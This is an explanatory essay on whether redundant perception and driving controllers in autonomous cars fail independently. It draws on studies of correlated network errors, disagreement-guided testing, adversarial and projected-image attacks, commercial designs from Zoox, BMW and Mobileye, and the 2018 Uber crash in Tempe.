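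Majority voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. About 68 percent of the possible groups of three never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and the worst had 419, whereas the worst single program had 10,469. Voting therefore removed almost all the errors that only one program made and left the shared ones.

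### Correlated errors in image networks

Gottschalk and colleagues measured error correlations between pairs of small neural networks that recognised handwritten letters or sorted tiny colour photographs into ten categories. Changing the networks' design or the method of choosing their random starting values made almost no difference to the correlation, but training each network on its own half of the data lowered it. The table shows this reduction for networks of the same design, and its last column applies the formula for joint failure to the measured values.

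| Task and training data | Error rate of each network | Error correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, shared data | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% |
| Letters, separate data | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% |
| Photographs, shared data | 27.7% | 0.73 | 22% |
| Photographs, separate data | 33.9% | 0.66 | 26% |

The networks trained on separate data were also less accurate. On letters, this cancelled out the benefit of their less correlated errors, and on photographs, joint failures became more common. An engineer who chose controllers by error correlation alone would have picked the worse pair for the photographs. Both halves of the data came from one collection, so they probably had much the same gaps. Recordings from another city or another company's cars could make a larger difference.

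Correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by the networks' combined uncertainty. In the most confident groups the correlation was close to 1, so when one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. In the least confident group it was between 0.23 and 0.45. A plausible explanation is that a few images are mislabeled or look exactly like something else, and mislead any network. An alarm based on disagreement or on the networks' own uncertainty would miss confident errors that the networks share.

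Training the networks with a penalty for repeating each other's mistakes helped only a little. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point from 93.5 percent. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but it also reduced the networks' average accuracy from 91 to 72 percent.

Different views of the same object worked better. Gottschalk and colleagues gave each of five networks images of three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a simple imitation of different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.24. All five networks were wrong at once on about 3 percent of the digits, compared with about 0.1 percent if their errors had been independent at the same accuracies.

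### The cost of proving low correlation

Independence is attractive to engineers because it would make testing cheap. Suppose they want to show with 95 percent confidence that all controllers fail together in fewer than one scene in a million. Testing the whole system directly takes about three million scenes without a single joint failure, from the formula

N ≥ −ln(0.05) / 0.000001

If two controllers were independent, we would only need to show that each fails in fewer than one scene in 1,000. That takes about 3,700 scenes per controller, using a slightly stricter confidence level for each test because there are two.

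But the engineers would first have to show that the error correlation is no larger than about 0.001. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of scenes, so detecting a correlation one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many scenes. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that the required number of scenes is about z² divided by the target rate of joint failure, where z² is at least 2.7. For a target of one in a million, that is 2.7 million scenes even if the true correlation is zero, which is nearly as many as the direct test requires.

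Counting failures leads to a similar figure. To show that controller B fails in fewer than one in 500 of the scenes where controller A fails, engineers need about 1,500 scenes where A failed, with B failing in none of them. Since A fails once in 1,000 scenes, they have to test about 1.5 million scenes.

Gottschalk and colleagues also estimate how much test data is needed to show that a car's perception system is safer than human drivers, measured by road deaths in Germany. Under their most favourable assumptions, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent systems reduces this to 52 million, but an error correlation of only 0.01 between them raises it to 37 billion. At the correlations they measured, they expect redundancy to reduce the test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

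### From small images to driving

These correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 may not apply to driving controllers. The networks were wrong on 9 to 34 percent of the images, and a usable controller fails far less often. As controllers improve, the correlation could rise if the remaining failures occur in scenes that are hard for all of them, or fall if better training removes their shared mistakes first. Driving also gives controllers time to recover. Two controllers may both misread one image and correct themselves a tenth of a second later, long before the car leaves its lane. But the car may already have moved into an unfamiliar position, where both are more likely to fail again. Digits seen from five angles are also all images, so they poorly represent the difference between a camera and a lidar.

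Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, studied a task closer to driving. They tested object detectors on 2,000 images from a simulated car and counted both missed objects and reports of objects that were not there as errors. One detector, YOLOv8n, was wrong on 19.4 percent of object-level results. YOLOv8n and four detectors of other designs were all wrong together on 4.4 percent. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been well under 0.1 percent.

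Using the same detector with five cameras was less effective, as all five views had errors in 9.7 percent of results. The cameras were at most 60 centimetres from the centre, so an object that was hard to recognise from one position was probably hard to recognise from all of them. The comparison also put the outer cameras at a disadvantage, because Nagao and Machida judged every view by the objects visible from the centre.

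Design affected shared errors much more among these detectors than among Gottschalk and colleagues' small networks. Two closely related detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, were both wrong on 15.6 percent of results, while a less similar pair, FCOS and SSD, were both wrong on 7.1 percent. Nagao and Machida's figures imply error correlations of roughly 0.7 for the related pair and 0.2 for the other, at similar average error rates. Even these may understate the danger, because when one detector reports a car that does not exist, the method counts the other as correct for not reporting it. The errors could overlap more on real objects, which are the ones a car can hit.

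### Whether more capable models err more alike

Newer driving systems often build on large pretrained models, so it matters how those models fail. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained models of different types on the same data and compared their errors. In a test with small photographs, networks of similar design made strongly correlated errors, while correlations between different types were often weak. In a test on financial news, errors were more widely correlated among language models from several developers, even though the models were pretrained separately. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' shared architecture, the transformer.

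In another of their tests, every pair of models that predicted house prices had positively correlated errors. Chance in the data causes part of such a correlation. If a house sells for far more than similar houses, all models will underestimate its price, however differently they work. Similarly, when a recorded driver swerves for no visible reason, every controller differs from the recording, and an engineer who counts this as a joint failure will overestimate the correlation.

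*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that twelve language models had written for 224 contest problems. Majority votes among three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and votes among five achieved 44 percent. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27 and 24 percent. Changing the programming language had a smaller effect than changing the model, and changing the instructions to the model had almost none.

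The programs failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On the scale Nogueira and colleagues use, where 0 means independence, the average rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. These scores exaggerate the increase, because the score also grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. Both scores correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

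Evidence conflicts on whether models fail more alike as they become more capable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a study by Goel and colleagues in which language models' errors became more correlated as their capability rose. If driving controllers follow this pattern, a company that replaces two mediocre controllers with two excellent ones will have fewer failures, but a larger share of them will be joint. When Nogueira and colleagues compared different models, however, the stronger ones had more distinctive failures, with a score of 0.80 for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.40 for two weaker models (lower means more distinctive). Programs from the same strong model still failed very much alike.

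The two studies used different tasks and measures. Nogueira and colleagues counted how often two programs failed the same test, whether or not their outputs matched. Goel and colleagues measured how often models agreed on their mistakes, beyond what chance would produce. Such agreement is closer to what a disagreement alarm misses, so their result is more worrying for driving, although neither study tested a driving controller.

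## Searching for situations in which every controller makes the same mistake

An error correlation shows roughly how often controllers fail together, but not in which scenes. The disagreement alarm doesn't go off when every controller makes the same mistake, so to find and correct these mistakes, engineers have to start from likely causes and from evidence that doesn't come from the controllers.

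### Where shared mistakes come from

Some events, such as flashing emergency lights at night, are absent or nearly absent from everyone's recordings. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used a Tesla's front camera to film a car whose emergency lights were off for 15 seconds and then on for 15 seconds. They ran four common object detectors on the footage. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and in three of the detectors they fell below 0.4 at times. A detector reports an object only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, so the car could disappear from its output. Images of such lights at night were so scarce that the researchers assembled their own collection of more than 40,000 images of emergency vehicles.

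All four detectors had also learned from COCO, a general image collection, before the test. Controllers that start from the same pretrained model can likewise inherit its gaps. Similarly, if three controllers take speed limits from the same map, and it still shows 80 km/h on a road now limited to 50, all three drive at 80.

Labelling errors spread across controllers when developers hire the same labelling company or give their labellers equally vague instructions. If labellers mark people pushing bicycles as cyclists, every controller that learns from those labels may predict that someone pushing a bicycle will cross the road at cycling speed.

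Controllers that use the same kind of sensor can all lose their view of the road at once. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes a US investigation covering about 3.2 million Teslas. The investigation concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras while the car's Full Self-Driving system was on. A second controller that received the same images would have had no better view.

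A clear image can also contain a misleading cue. *bAdvertisement* (2022) includes pictures of a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light. Two camera controllers that recognise traffic lights mainly by colour and shape might both brake when they see the moon.

Finally, controllers can detect everything correctly and still apply the wrong rule. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether Waymo had fixed a defect that could make its cars pass stopped school buses. The cars first slowed or stopped, then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the software in all affected cars. NHTSA has not determined the causes yet, but a car that treated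 the bus like an ordinary stop sign would behave this way. The case involves one company's software, so it doesn't show that other companies' controllers make the same mistake, but they easily could if their engineers misunderstood the same rule or their driving recordings came from a country without it.

### What a search guided by disagreement finds

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) built *DeepXplore*, a program that searches for images on which several networks give different answers. It starts with an image on which they agree and calculates how small changes would affect each network's output. It then changes the image step by step to move one network's output away from the shared answer while keeping the others' the same. The program also favours changes that activate parts of the networks that earlier tests left inactive, which makes it less likely to find the same fault repeatedly.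 Engineers can restrict it to realistic changes, such as different lighting or dirt on the lens.

The researchers tested three steering networks based on DAVE-2, starting from 2,000 road images and changing only the brightness. The program found 1,720 differences for one network, 1,866 for another and 1,930 for the third. One network correctly steered left in the original image but steered right, into the guardrail, when the image was made slightly darker. The counts overstate the number of separate faults, because many altered images can expose the same one. Still, the program found these errors without anyone labelling the images. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls this kind of comparison a pseudo-oracle because it substitutes for an oracle, which in testing means a source of correct answers.

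Comparing the controllers' outputs can't replace knowing the right answer when all the controllers make the same mistake. Suppose three controllers follow the old lane markings through roadworks and would still follow them if the image were slightly darker or brighter. The difference between their outputs is zero, and no small change to the image increases it, so the search has no direction to follow.

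A larger change might make one controller respond to the cones and steer left. The program would record a difference but could not determine which controller was right. Pei and colleagues suggest labelling such images by majority vote for retraining. Here the vote would label following the old paint as correct, and retraining would make the one controller that had responded to the cones ignore them.

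The DeepXplore paper acknowledges that its program cannot find a mistake that all the networks make, but considers this a minor problem because developers mostly build and train networks independently. Later researchers measured joint failures that make this hard to accept. The paper's own three steering networks had similar designs and were trained on the same dataset.

Another of their experiments shows that differences are harder to find between networks with similar training data. They compared pairs of networks that recognise handwritten digits. When the networks' training sets differed by 10,000 images out of 60,000, the program needed an average of 257 steps to find a difference. When they differed by 100 images, it needed 616 steps, and when they differed by a single image, it found nothing in 1,000 steps.

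The program can help find labelling errors if at least one network learned from correct labels. Pei and colleagues relabelled 30 percent of the nines in a training set as ones and trained a network on it. They searched for images that this network classified differently from one trained on the original labels, then looked for similar images in the training set. This identified 95.6 percent of the wrong labels. If both networks had learned from the wrong labels, they would probably have classified these digits the same way, and the search would have had no differences to trace back to the training set.

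A search guided by disagreement finds mistakes that at least one controller avoids. These are the same mistakes that a disagreement alarm might catch on the road.

### Searching with outside evidence

Crashes are the most direct evidence of shared mistakes. Engineers can save the disagreement score with every recording, then review the crashes and near misses in which the score stayed low. Feldman and colleagues began with 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles, and their test found a plausible technical cause. It may not be the actual cause, because they had no access to Tesla's detectors and other investigators had named driver distraction as a primary cause. Removing the glare from the images and adding a detector retrained on emergency lights was a partial remedy, raising average confidence by 0.20 for two of the detectors.

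Crash reviews miss mistakes that have not yet caused visible harm. If a car passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing, there is no crash to review. A car's records may also omit a near miss if the car never detected the object it almost hit. Rare crashes also take a long time to appear. If a blind spot causes one crash per ten million kilometres, a test fleet that drives one million kilometres has only about a 10 percent chance of having such a crash.

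Engineers can find some blind spots earlier by running the controllers in the background while a person drives and saving the scenes in which the controllers agree with each other but not with the driver. At the roadworks, both controllers might steer straight while the driver steers four degrees left. The disagreement score would be zero, but the scene would be saved for review because the controllers differ from the driver. Many such differences will be harmless. The method also misses bad habits that the controllers learned from people. If drivers commonly roll through stop signs, controllers trained on their recordings will do the same, so the scene won't be saved when another driver does it.

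A simulator gives a more reliable answer because it tracks the position of every object and can detect every collision. But it contains only what its developers included. If they did not model how flashing lights affect a camera, tests with a simulated fire engine will never reveal mistakes caused by that effect.

Engineers can rehearse for events missing from every dataset by removing a whole category of scene, such as roadworks, from all the controllers' training data and then testing the controllers on it. Filos and colleagues did this with roundabouts. The important result is how often the controllers fail with low disagreement. But engineers can only hold out categories they have thought of and recorded, and good results for roadworks don't guarantee that the controllers will disagree when they encounter a landslide. The test is also too easy if the controllers build on a model whose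 pretraining data included roadworks.

Engineers can compare each controller with itself by altering a scene in a way that should not change the right action. If a controller steers differently after a slight change in brightness, at least one of its two answers is probably wrong, even if every other controller changes in the same way. Similarly, in the experiment with emergency lights, the car was there whether the lights were on or off, so the drop in confidence revealed a fault. Comparing the detectors with each other would have revealed it only if they lost the car at different moments.

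This method misses consistent errors, such as following the old paint in both sunshine and shade. Engineers also have to be sure that altering the image doesn't change the right action. A slightly darker image should not change the steering, but a much darker one should make the car slow down.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can raise an alarm even when all the controllers agree. SelfOracle, the image-reconstruction monitor, might respond to flashing lights that confuse every controller. It would be less useful against a mislabelled cyclist, an outdated speed limit or a misread school-bus rule, because those scenes look normal. Unfamiliar scenes can also be harmless, so a detector can raise false alarms, as SelfOracle did in bad weather.

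### Why one misleading image can affect several networks

Someone can also create a shared mistake on purpose. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network give a wrong answer. Adversarial images often mislead other networks too, including ones with different designs and training data.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) traces shared mistakes to the data. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps predict the right label, including brittle patterns that a small change to the image can reverse. Networks trained on separate samples of similar data tend to learn similar brittle patterns, so an image that exploits them to fool one network can fool others. In a simple example from *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), two small models trained on different sets of handwritten threes and sevens learned similar weights. The same effect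 occurs with road images. *PHANTOM* (2025) attributes the success of one deceptive image against several detectors to similarities in how they extract features.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the brittle patterns that helped networks trained on labelled images were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. They therefore see the patterns as shortcuts tied to one kind of training. If so, controllers trained by different methods might be harder to mislead at the same time, although they also found that the other training methods did not make networks robust.

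A misleading image keeps disagreement low only if the networks give similar wrong answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a study by Liu and colleagues (2017), who easily found images that misled several networks but rarely got them all to give one chosen wrong answer. Networks that choose among dozens of traffic signs may disagree when an image misleads them, and that disagreement would signal uncertainty. If the networks only report whether there is a pedestrian ahead, there is only one wrong answer, so misled networks would still agree.

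*RobustBlack* (2024) cites results in which images altered to fool ordinary networks did not fool networks trained to resist such changes. This suggests including at least one resistant network in the ensemble.

Unlike attacks that depend on brittle patterns, projected images exploit what the network is meant to do, as *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) points out. A network that is good at recognising stop signs will also recognise a picture of one.

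### Projected pedestrians and road signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested whether two commercial driver-assistance systems from different companies, one in a Tesla Model X and the other the Mobileye 630, could distinguish projected or displayed images from real objects. The Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian and stopped in the middle of the road for a stop sign that appeared briefly in a billboard advertisement. The Mobileye system gave false notifications for a projected road sign.

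Nassi and colleagues attribute this to training that never taught the networks to distinguish real objects from fake ones, rather than to a programming bug. Their results are good evidence that systems from separate companies can have the same weakness, but they do not show how often one image would mislead both systems at once.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should not have detected a solid object where there was only a picture. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car followed a cautious policy of braking for anything the camera reported. If so, the car had the information needed for a disagreement alarm, and the difficulty was deciding how to respond. Ignoring the camera could kill a real pedestrian, while braking hard for a picture could cause a rear-end collision. Slowing gently while the sensors gather more evidence is a reasonable compromise when there is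 enough distance.

The researchers also proposed GhostBusters, a detector that uses only the camera. Four small networks each examine one aspect of a detected object: its light, surface, surroundings or apparent depth. Another network combines their outputs and classifies the object as real or fake. In tests on road signs, the detector caught 99.4 percent of the fakes without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6 percent.

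The four small networks disagreed about something in 90 percent of the test cases, so an alarm triggered by any disagreement would have gone off almost constantly. The combining network therefore had to learn which patterns of answers indicated a fake. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the detector may do worse in new places. It would also have less evidence to use with a printed picture, which reflects light much as a real sign does.

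### Voting on altered traffic signs

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) tested whether three networks resist altered images better than one. The networks had different designs but learned from the same set of German traffic signs. The researchers favour weighted soft voting, in which each network gives a probability to every possible sign. The system multiplies each probability by that network's weight, adds the results for each sign across the networks and chooses the sign with the highest total.

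A network's weight is inversely proportional to its risk score, which depends on how often it makes errors and how dangerous they are. A severe error, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, counts ten times as much as a minor one, and harmless errors don't count. The table shows results for 6,315 images before and after a strong attack that changed each image slightly.

| System | Correct, original images | Correct, altered images | Severe errors, altered images |
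|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 46.90% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.34% | 56.77% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 55.47% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.89% | 61.74% | 338 |
| Soft vote, equal weights | 98.34% | 61.85% | 66 |
| Soft vote, safety weights | 98.35% | 62.20% | 48 |

Weighted soft voting made 59 percent fewer severe errors than the best single network, but it still misread about 2,400 of the altered signs. Most of the reduction came from adding up the probabilities, since doing so with equal weights already lowered the number of severe errors from 118 to 66.

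Majority voting produced more severe errors than either VGG16 or EfficientNetB0 alone. A likely reason is that Gao and colleagues used AlexNet's answer whenever all three networks disagreed, although AlexNet was the weakest. In a car, a three-way split would be a good reason to slow down instead of following any one network.

Gao and colleagues do not say which network the altered images were made for, so the results do not show how often images made to deceive one network also deceived the others. They also did not test disagreement as an alarm. The three networks may have clearly disagreed in some of the 2,400 errors and all given the same wrong answer in others.

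More elaborate voting does not remove this problem. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose voting rules from distributed computing that can tolerate f faulty modules if there are at least 3f + 1 in total. A system of four or five modules can therefore tolerate only one faulty module, but a shared blind spot can make several fail at once. deVadoss and Artzt recommend using different designs and training data to reduce this risk.

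In one example, four of a car's modules classify an object as a harmless plastic bag and one classifies it as a person. The majority vote keeps the car moving, which avoids a needless stop if the four are right. If the four share a blind spot, the vote overrules the only module that recognised the person. A disagreement alarm could still slow the car in that case.

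## Judging redundancy claims for cars on the road

A company can call its cars redundant because they have two computers, two kinds of sensor or two separately written driving programs. Each of these protects against different failures. Two identical computers running the same program can reveal a hardware fault in one of them, but if the program follows old lane markings into roadworks, both computers calculate the same wrong steering angle. Detecting this kind of error takes a program that interprets the road differently.

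Several commercial designs include a second driving program. Where the companies have explained how they resolve conflicts, either one system overrules another or the car switches to a backup. None of these rules uses the size of the disagreement to estimate uncertainty, unlike Fridman and colleagues' research car, which did so with Autopilot.

### Cars with a separate safety check

Zoox runs robotaxis on public roads. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), published by CleanTechnica but written by Zoox, describes a main driving system and a separate collision checker. The checker uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the main system's planned path is safe, and can intervene if it is not. A Zoox job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, describes what appears to be the same checker, which processes raw sensor data with geometric methods and deep learning to look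 for near-collisions along the intended path.

The software is therefore separate, but the sensors are apparently shared. A geometric method can detect that something solid is in the way without recognising what it is, so it might still stop the car for an overturned trailer that the main system never learned to recognise. But a collision checker would not flag the car for illegally passing a stopped school bus when no child is in its path.

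A 2025 recall is relevant to assessing this design. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a Zoox vehicle that was stopped or moving slower than 0.5 metres per second could, in rare cases, drive on without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. Zoox pointed to another parallel system that detects impacts and notifies remote staff, but that system helps only after contact. An assessor would still need to know whether the collision checker also lost track of the person.

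Zoox combines simulation and real driving to estimate how many miles its cars travel per collision, injury and death. Its target is to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, though The Next Web (2026) notes that the company does not define "significantly" or publish its fleet's current figure. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) adds that the method is the company's own, not an independent certification. Zoox told Axios that 3 million miles of real driving gave it high confidence in its predictions. That is enough to check the predicted rate of minor collisions, but human drivers in the US average tens of millions of miles per death, so the estimate for deaths must come mostly from simulation. If the simulator does not reproduce a condition that misleads both the planner and the checker, the estimate omits the deaths that condition would cause. Zoox's published summary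 gives no figure for how often the planner and checker fail together.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, in which a "comfort channel" plans the driving from all the sensors combined. The car also calculates safety limits from individual sensor channels, and switches to a safe fallback path if it violates two or more of these limits. Requiring two violations prevents a single sensor's false detection from causing an emergency stop. But if only one sensor channel detects a real obstacle, the fallback does not start, and the car depends on the comfort channel to react.

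*The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several designs of this kind and explains why engineers accept that drawback. A single safety channel can catch the main system's mistakes only if it doesn't make them at the same time, and its own false alarms cause needless interventions. Very different perception systems disagree in many harmless ways, so comparing them directly can repeatedly trigger the car's fallback and stop it.

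Nvidia's software for Mercedes-Benz also combines two approaches, but the evidence about it is thinner. Nvidia describes its safety platform, Halos, as a mix of classical software and learned end-to-end models. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that the full system includes a learned model called Alpamayo, a "policy and safety evaluator" and classical driving tools. Nvidia presents the new Mercedes CLA as the first car with its driving software, at "Level 2++", so a person still has to supervise. The evaluator may well choose between the learned and classical systems, but its name does not establish that. The list of components also does not show whether the two systems use the same sensor data or learned from the same recordings.

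### Mobileye's camera and radar-lidar systems

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, has made the most explicit case for separate systems. One of its systems perceives the road with cameras and the other with radar and lidar. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a development car that can drive on the first system alone and another that can drive on the second alone. Most companies instead combine data from all their sensors into one model of the surroundings. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) objects that this gives no independence, because the combined model relies on every sensor.

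The two development cars show that each system can drive, but not how often both fail in the same place. To measure that, engineers have to run both systems on the same road at the same time and record the failures of each.

Ordinary customers cannot yet buy this design. Mobileye's annual report for 2025 lists Chauffeur, for private cars, and Drive, for robotaxis and other fleets, among products that the company expects to deploy commercially. Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, reports that the company also plans its own robotaxi service in a US city. Mobileye has already delivered more than 350,000 units of its SuperVision system, which relies mainly on cameras and requires the driver to watch the road.

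Chauffeur will have two circuit boards that do different work, unlike duplicate computers. The first processes camera images and maps. The second processes radar and lidar data and runs the software that combines the results. A fault in the second board could affect both the radar-lidar system and the software that settles conflicts, so an assessor should ask how the car stops if that board fails. Mobileye also lists one mapping system and one set of safe-driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for the whole product. If the map or a rule is wrong, separate sensors may not reveal it.

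Mobileye settles conflicts with a rule it calls Primary-Guardian-Fallback. In an example from its slides, the Primary predicts where the lane is, the Guardian checks whether that prediction is valid, and the Fallback makes its own prediction. If the Guardian approves the Primary's prediction, the car uses it. Otherwise the car uses the Fallback's. This avoids a vote, which would be difficult because the paths never match exactly.

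The slides state a theorem: if each of the three fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined failure rate is of the order of ε². There are three ways to fail. The Primary can be wrong and the Guardian wrongly approve it, the Primary can be wrong and the Fallback wrong too, or the Guardian can reject a correct Primary when the Fallback is wrong. If each part fails with probability exactly ε, the total is

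ε² + 2ε²(1 − ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³

This is exactly the failure rate of a majority vote among three systems, which supports Mobileye's description of the rule as equivalent to one. With ε at one in 1,000, the car fails about three times in a million, but that figure depends heavily on the assumption that the systems fail independently. If the Primary's and the Guardian's failures had a correlation of only 0.1, the joint-failure formula would give about 100 wrong approvals in a million.

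At the roadworks, the Primary might predict that the lane follows the old paint. If the Guardian also learned that lanes run between painted lines, it approves that prediction. The Fallback, working from lidar, might have found the corridor between the cones, but the car does not use its output. An alarm that compared the Primary with the Fallback would go off in this case. Mobileye's rule is meant to choose an output, and it can discard the disagreement that shows the car should be uncertain.

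| Design | What is separate | What is apparently shared | How the car resolves a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | Perception and algorithms of the collision checker | Sensors | The checker can overrule the planned path |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Safety limits from individual sensor channels | Sensors, which the main planner also uses | Two violated limits trigger a fallback path |
| Mobileye Chauffeur | Camera system and radar-lidar system | Maps and safe-driving rules | The Guardian accepts the Primary, or the Fallback takes over |

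### Approximate independence

Mobileye's argument for separate systems goes back to its 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The paper sets a target of one accident caused by the car's own mistake per billion hours. Testing the complete sensing system directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

The paper proposes three subsystems that use different technologies and vote on whether a situation is dangerous. It distinguishes a miss, in which a subsystem considers a dangerous situation safe, from a ghost, in which it considers a safe situation dangerous. It does not require complete independence. Two failures r₁ and r₂ are "one side c-approximate independent" if

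P(r₁ and r₂) ≤ c × P(r₁) × P(r₂)

With c = 1, the two failures happen together no more often than they would if they were independent, while with c = 10 the rate can be up to ten times as high. The definition sets only an upper limit because only an excess of joint failures is dangerous.

The vote misses a danger only if at least two of the three subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, both members of any given pair miss with probability at most cp². There are three pairs, so the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the total probability of error is at most 6cp².

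If c is 1, the target of one in a billion hours allows each subsystem about one miss and one ghost in 77,000 hours. Engineers can test each subsystem separately for that rate, so the paper says about 10⁵ examples are enough instead of 10⁹. The method also tolerates some dependence. With c = 100, each subsystem may make each type of error only once in 775,000 hours, which is still far less demanding than once in a billion hours.

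The paper gives physical reasons to expect c to be small. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but according to the paper, it is likely to make cameras miss objects and lidar report ghosts caused by particles in the air. The paper counts misses and ghosts separately, so these would not be joint failures. It adds that fog-affected lidar would make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would be less dangerous.

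These reasons make independence more plausible in some conditions, but they are not measurements. Dense fog can also weaken a lidar's signal so much that the lidar misses an object, and then the camera and lidar fail in the same way. Even if the sensors had nothing in common, some scenes would still be harder than others. In the earlier example from Eckhardt and Lee's model, controllers fail half the time in one percent of scenes and never elsewhere, and this difference alone makes c equal to 100.

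A low error correlation doesn't guarantee a small c either. If each subsystem fails once in 77,000 hours and the correlation is 0.01, the joint-failure formula gives a c of nearly 800, so the combined system fails almost 800 times as often as the target allows.

Engineers cannot determine c by testing each subsystem separately, and measuring it runs into the data problem that Gottschalk and colleagues described for error correlation. In the example with c = 100, engineers would need about 18 billion hours without a joint failure to confirm that value for one pair with 95 percent confidence. Staged tests in fog or low sun can quickly show that c is too large, but not that it is small in conditions nobody thought to stage.

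The 2017 calculation also needs three subsystems, whereas Mobileye's later design has two main sensing systems. In its account of its safety method, Mobileye gives the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two systems' probabilities. That holds if their misses are independent and the car reacts whenever either system reports the object. But either system can then cause needless braking, so the rates of false detections add up instead of multiplying. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* describes the same problem for three sensors, where braking whenever any one sensor triggers it makes unnecessary braking three times as likely. The Guardian is meant to solve this problem, but its errors then have to be independent as well.

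### A disabled backup in Tempe

A second system is useless if engineers switch it off to avoid conflicts with the first. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident investigators' final report, states that Uber's driving system was active and that the operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes.

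According to the investigators' preliminary report, as described by Fortune (2018), the system classified Herzberg first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary. But Uber did not allow emergency braking under computer control, and it had disabled Volvo's own automatic braking. Uber said this was "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). The car depended on the operator to intervene but had no way to alert her. She began to steer less than a second before the impact and braked only after it.

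An alert at that point would probably have come too late, since drivers take about 2.7 seconds on average to start steering or braking after a request to take over. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the speed by about 9 metres per second. The preliminary report did not determine the cause of the crash or establish that Volvo's system would have prevented it.

Uber later told Streetsblog USA (2019) that Volvo's system was designed for a human driver and was not compatible at the time with Uber's own. This is plausible, because two systems that can both brake may interfere, and frequent false alarms are dangerous in traffic. But Uber resolved the conflict by removing Volvo's system, when it could have built a rule for deciding between the two or at least a warning.

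The investigators also found no faults or diagnostic messages, and KQED quotes them as saying the self-driving system was "operating normally". An identical second computer would therefore have found nothing to report. The changing classifications were a sign of uncertainty within a single system, but Uber had not linked them to any response that could take effect in time.

### What safety standards ask

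ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in cars, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It requires engineers to analyse dependent failures before relying on redundancy. These include failures with a common cause, such as two computers losing the same power supply, and cascading failures, in which one part's failure makes another fail. Engineers give each safety goal an integrity level, from A to D, which determines how strict the development must be. They may divide a requirement between two parts with lower levels only if the parts are sufficiently independent.

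Redundancy does not always allow lower levels. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* analyses a voting design in which every requirement keeps the original level, B, and each channel has to meet the same standard as it would alone. Zoox follows ISO 26262 for its vehicle platform. It uses fault trees, diagrams of how combinations of faults lead to an accident, to check how well redundancy and onboard monitors cover single faults. A fault tree can include the joint failure of two driving programs, but multiplying their failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent.

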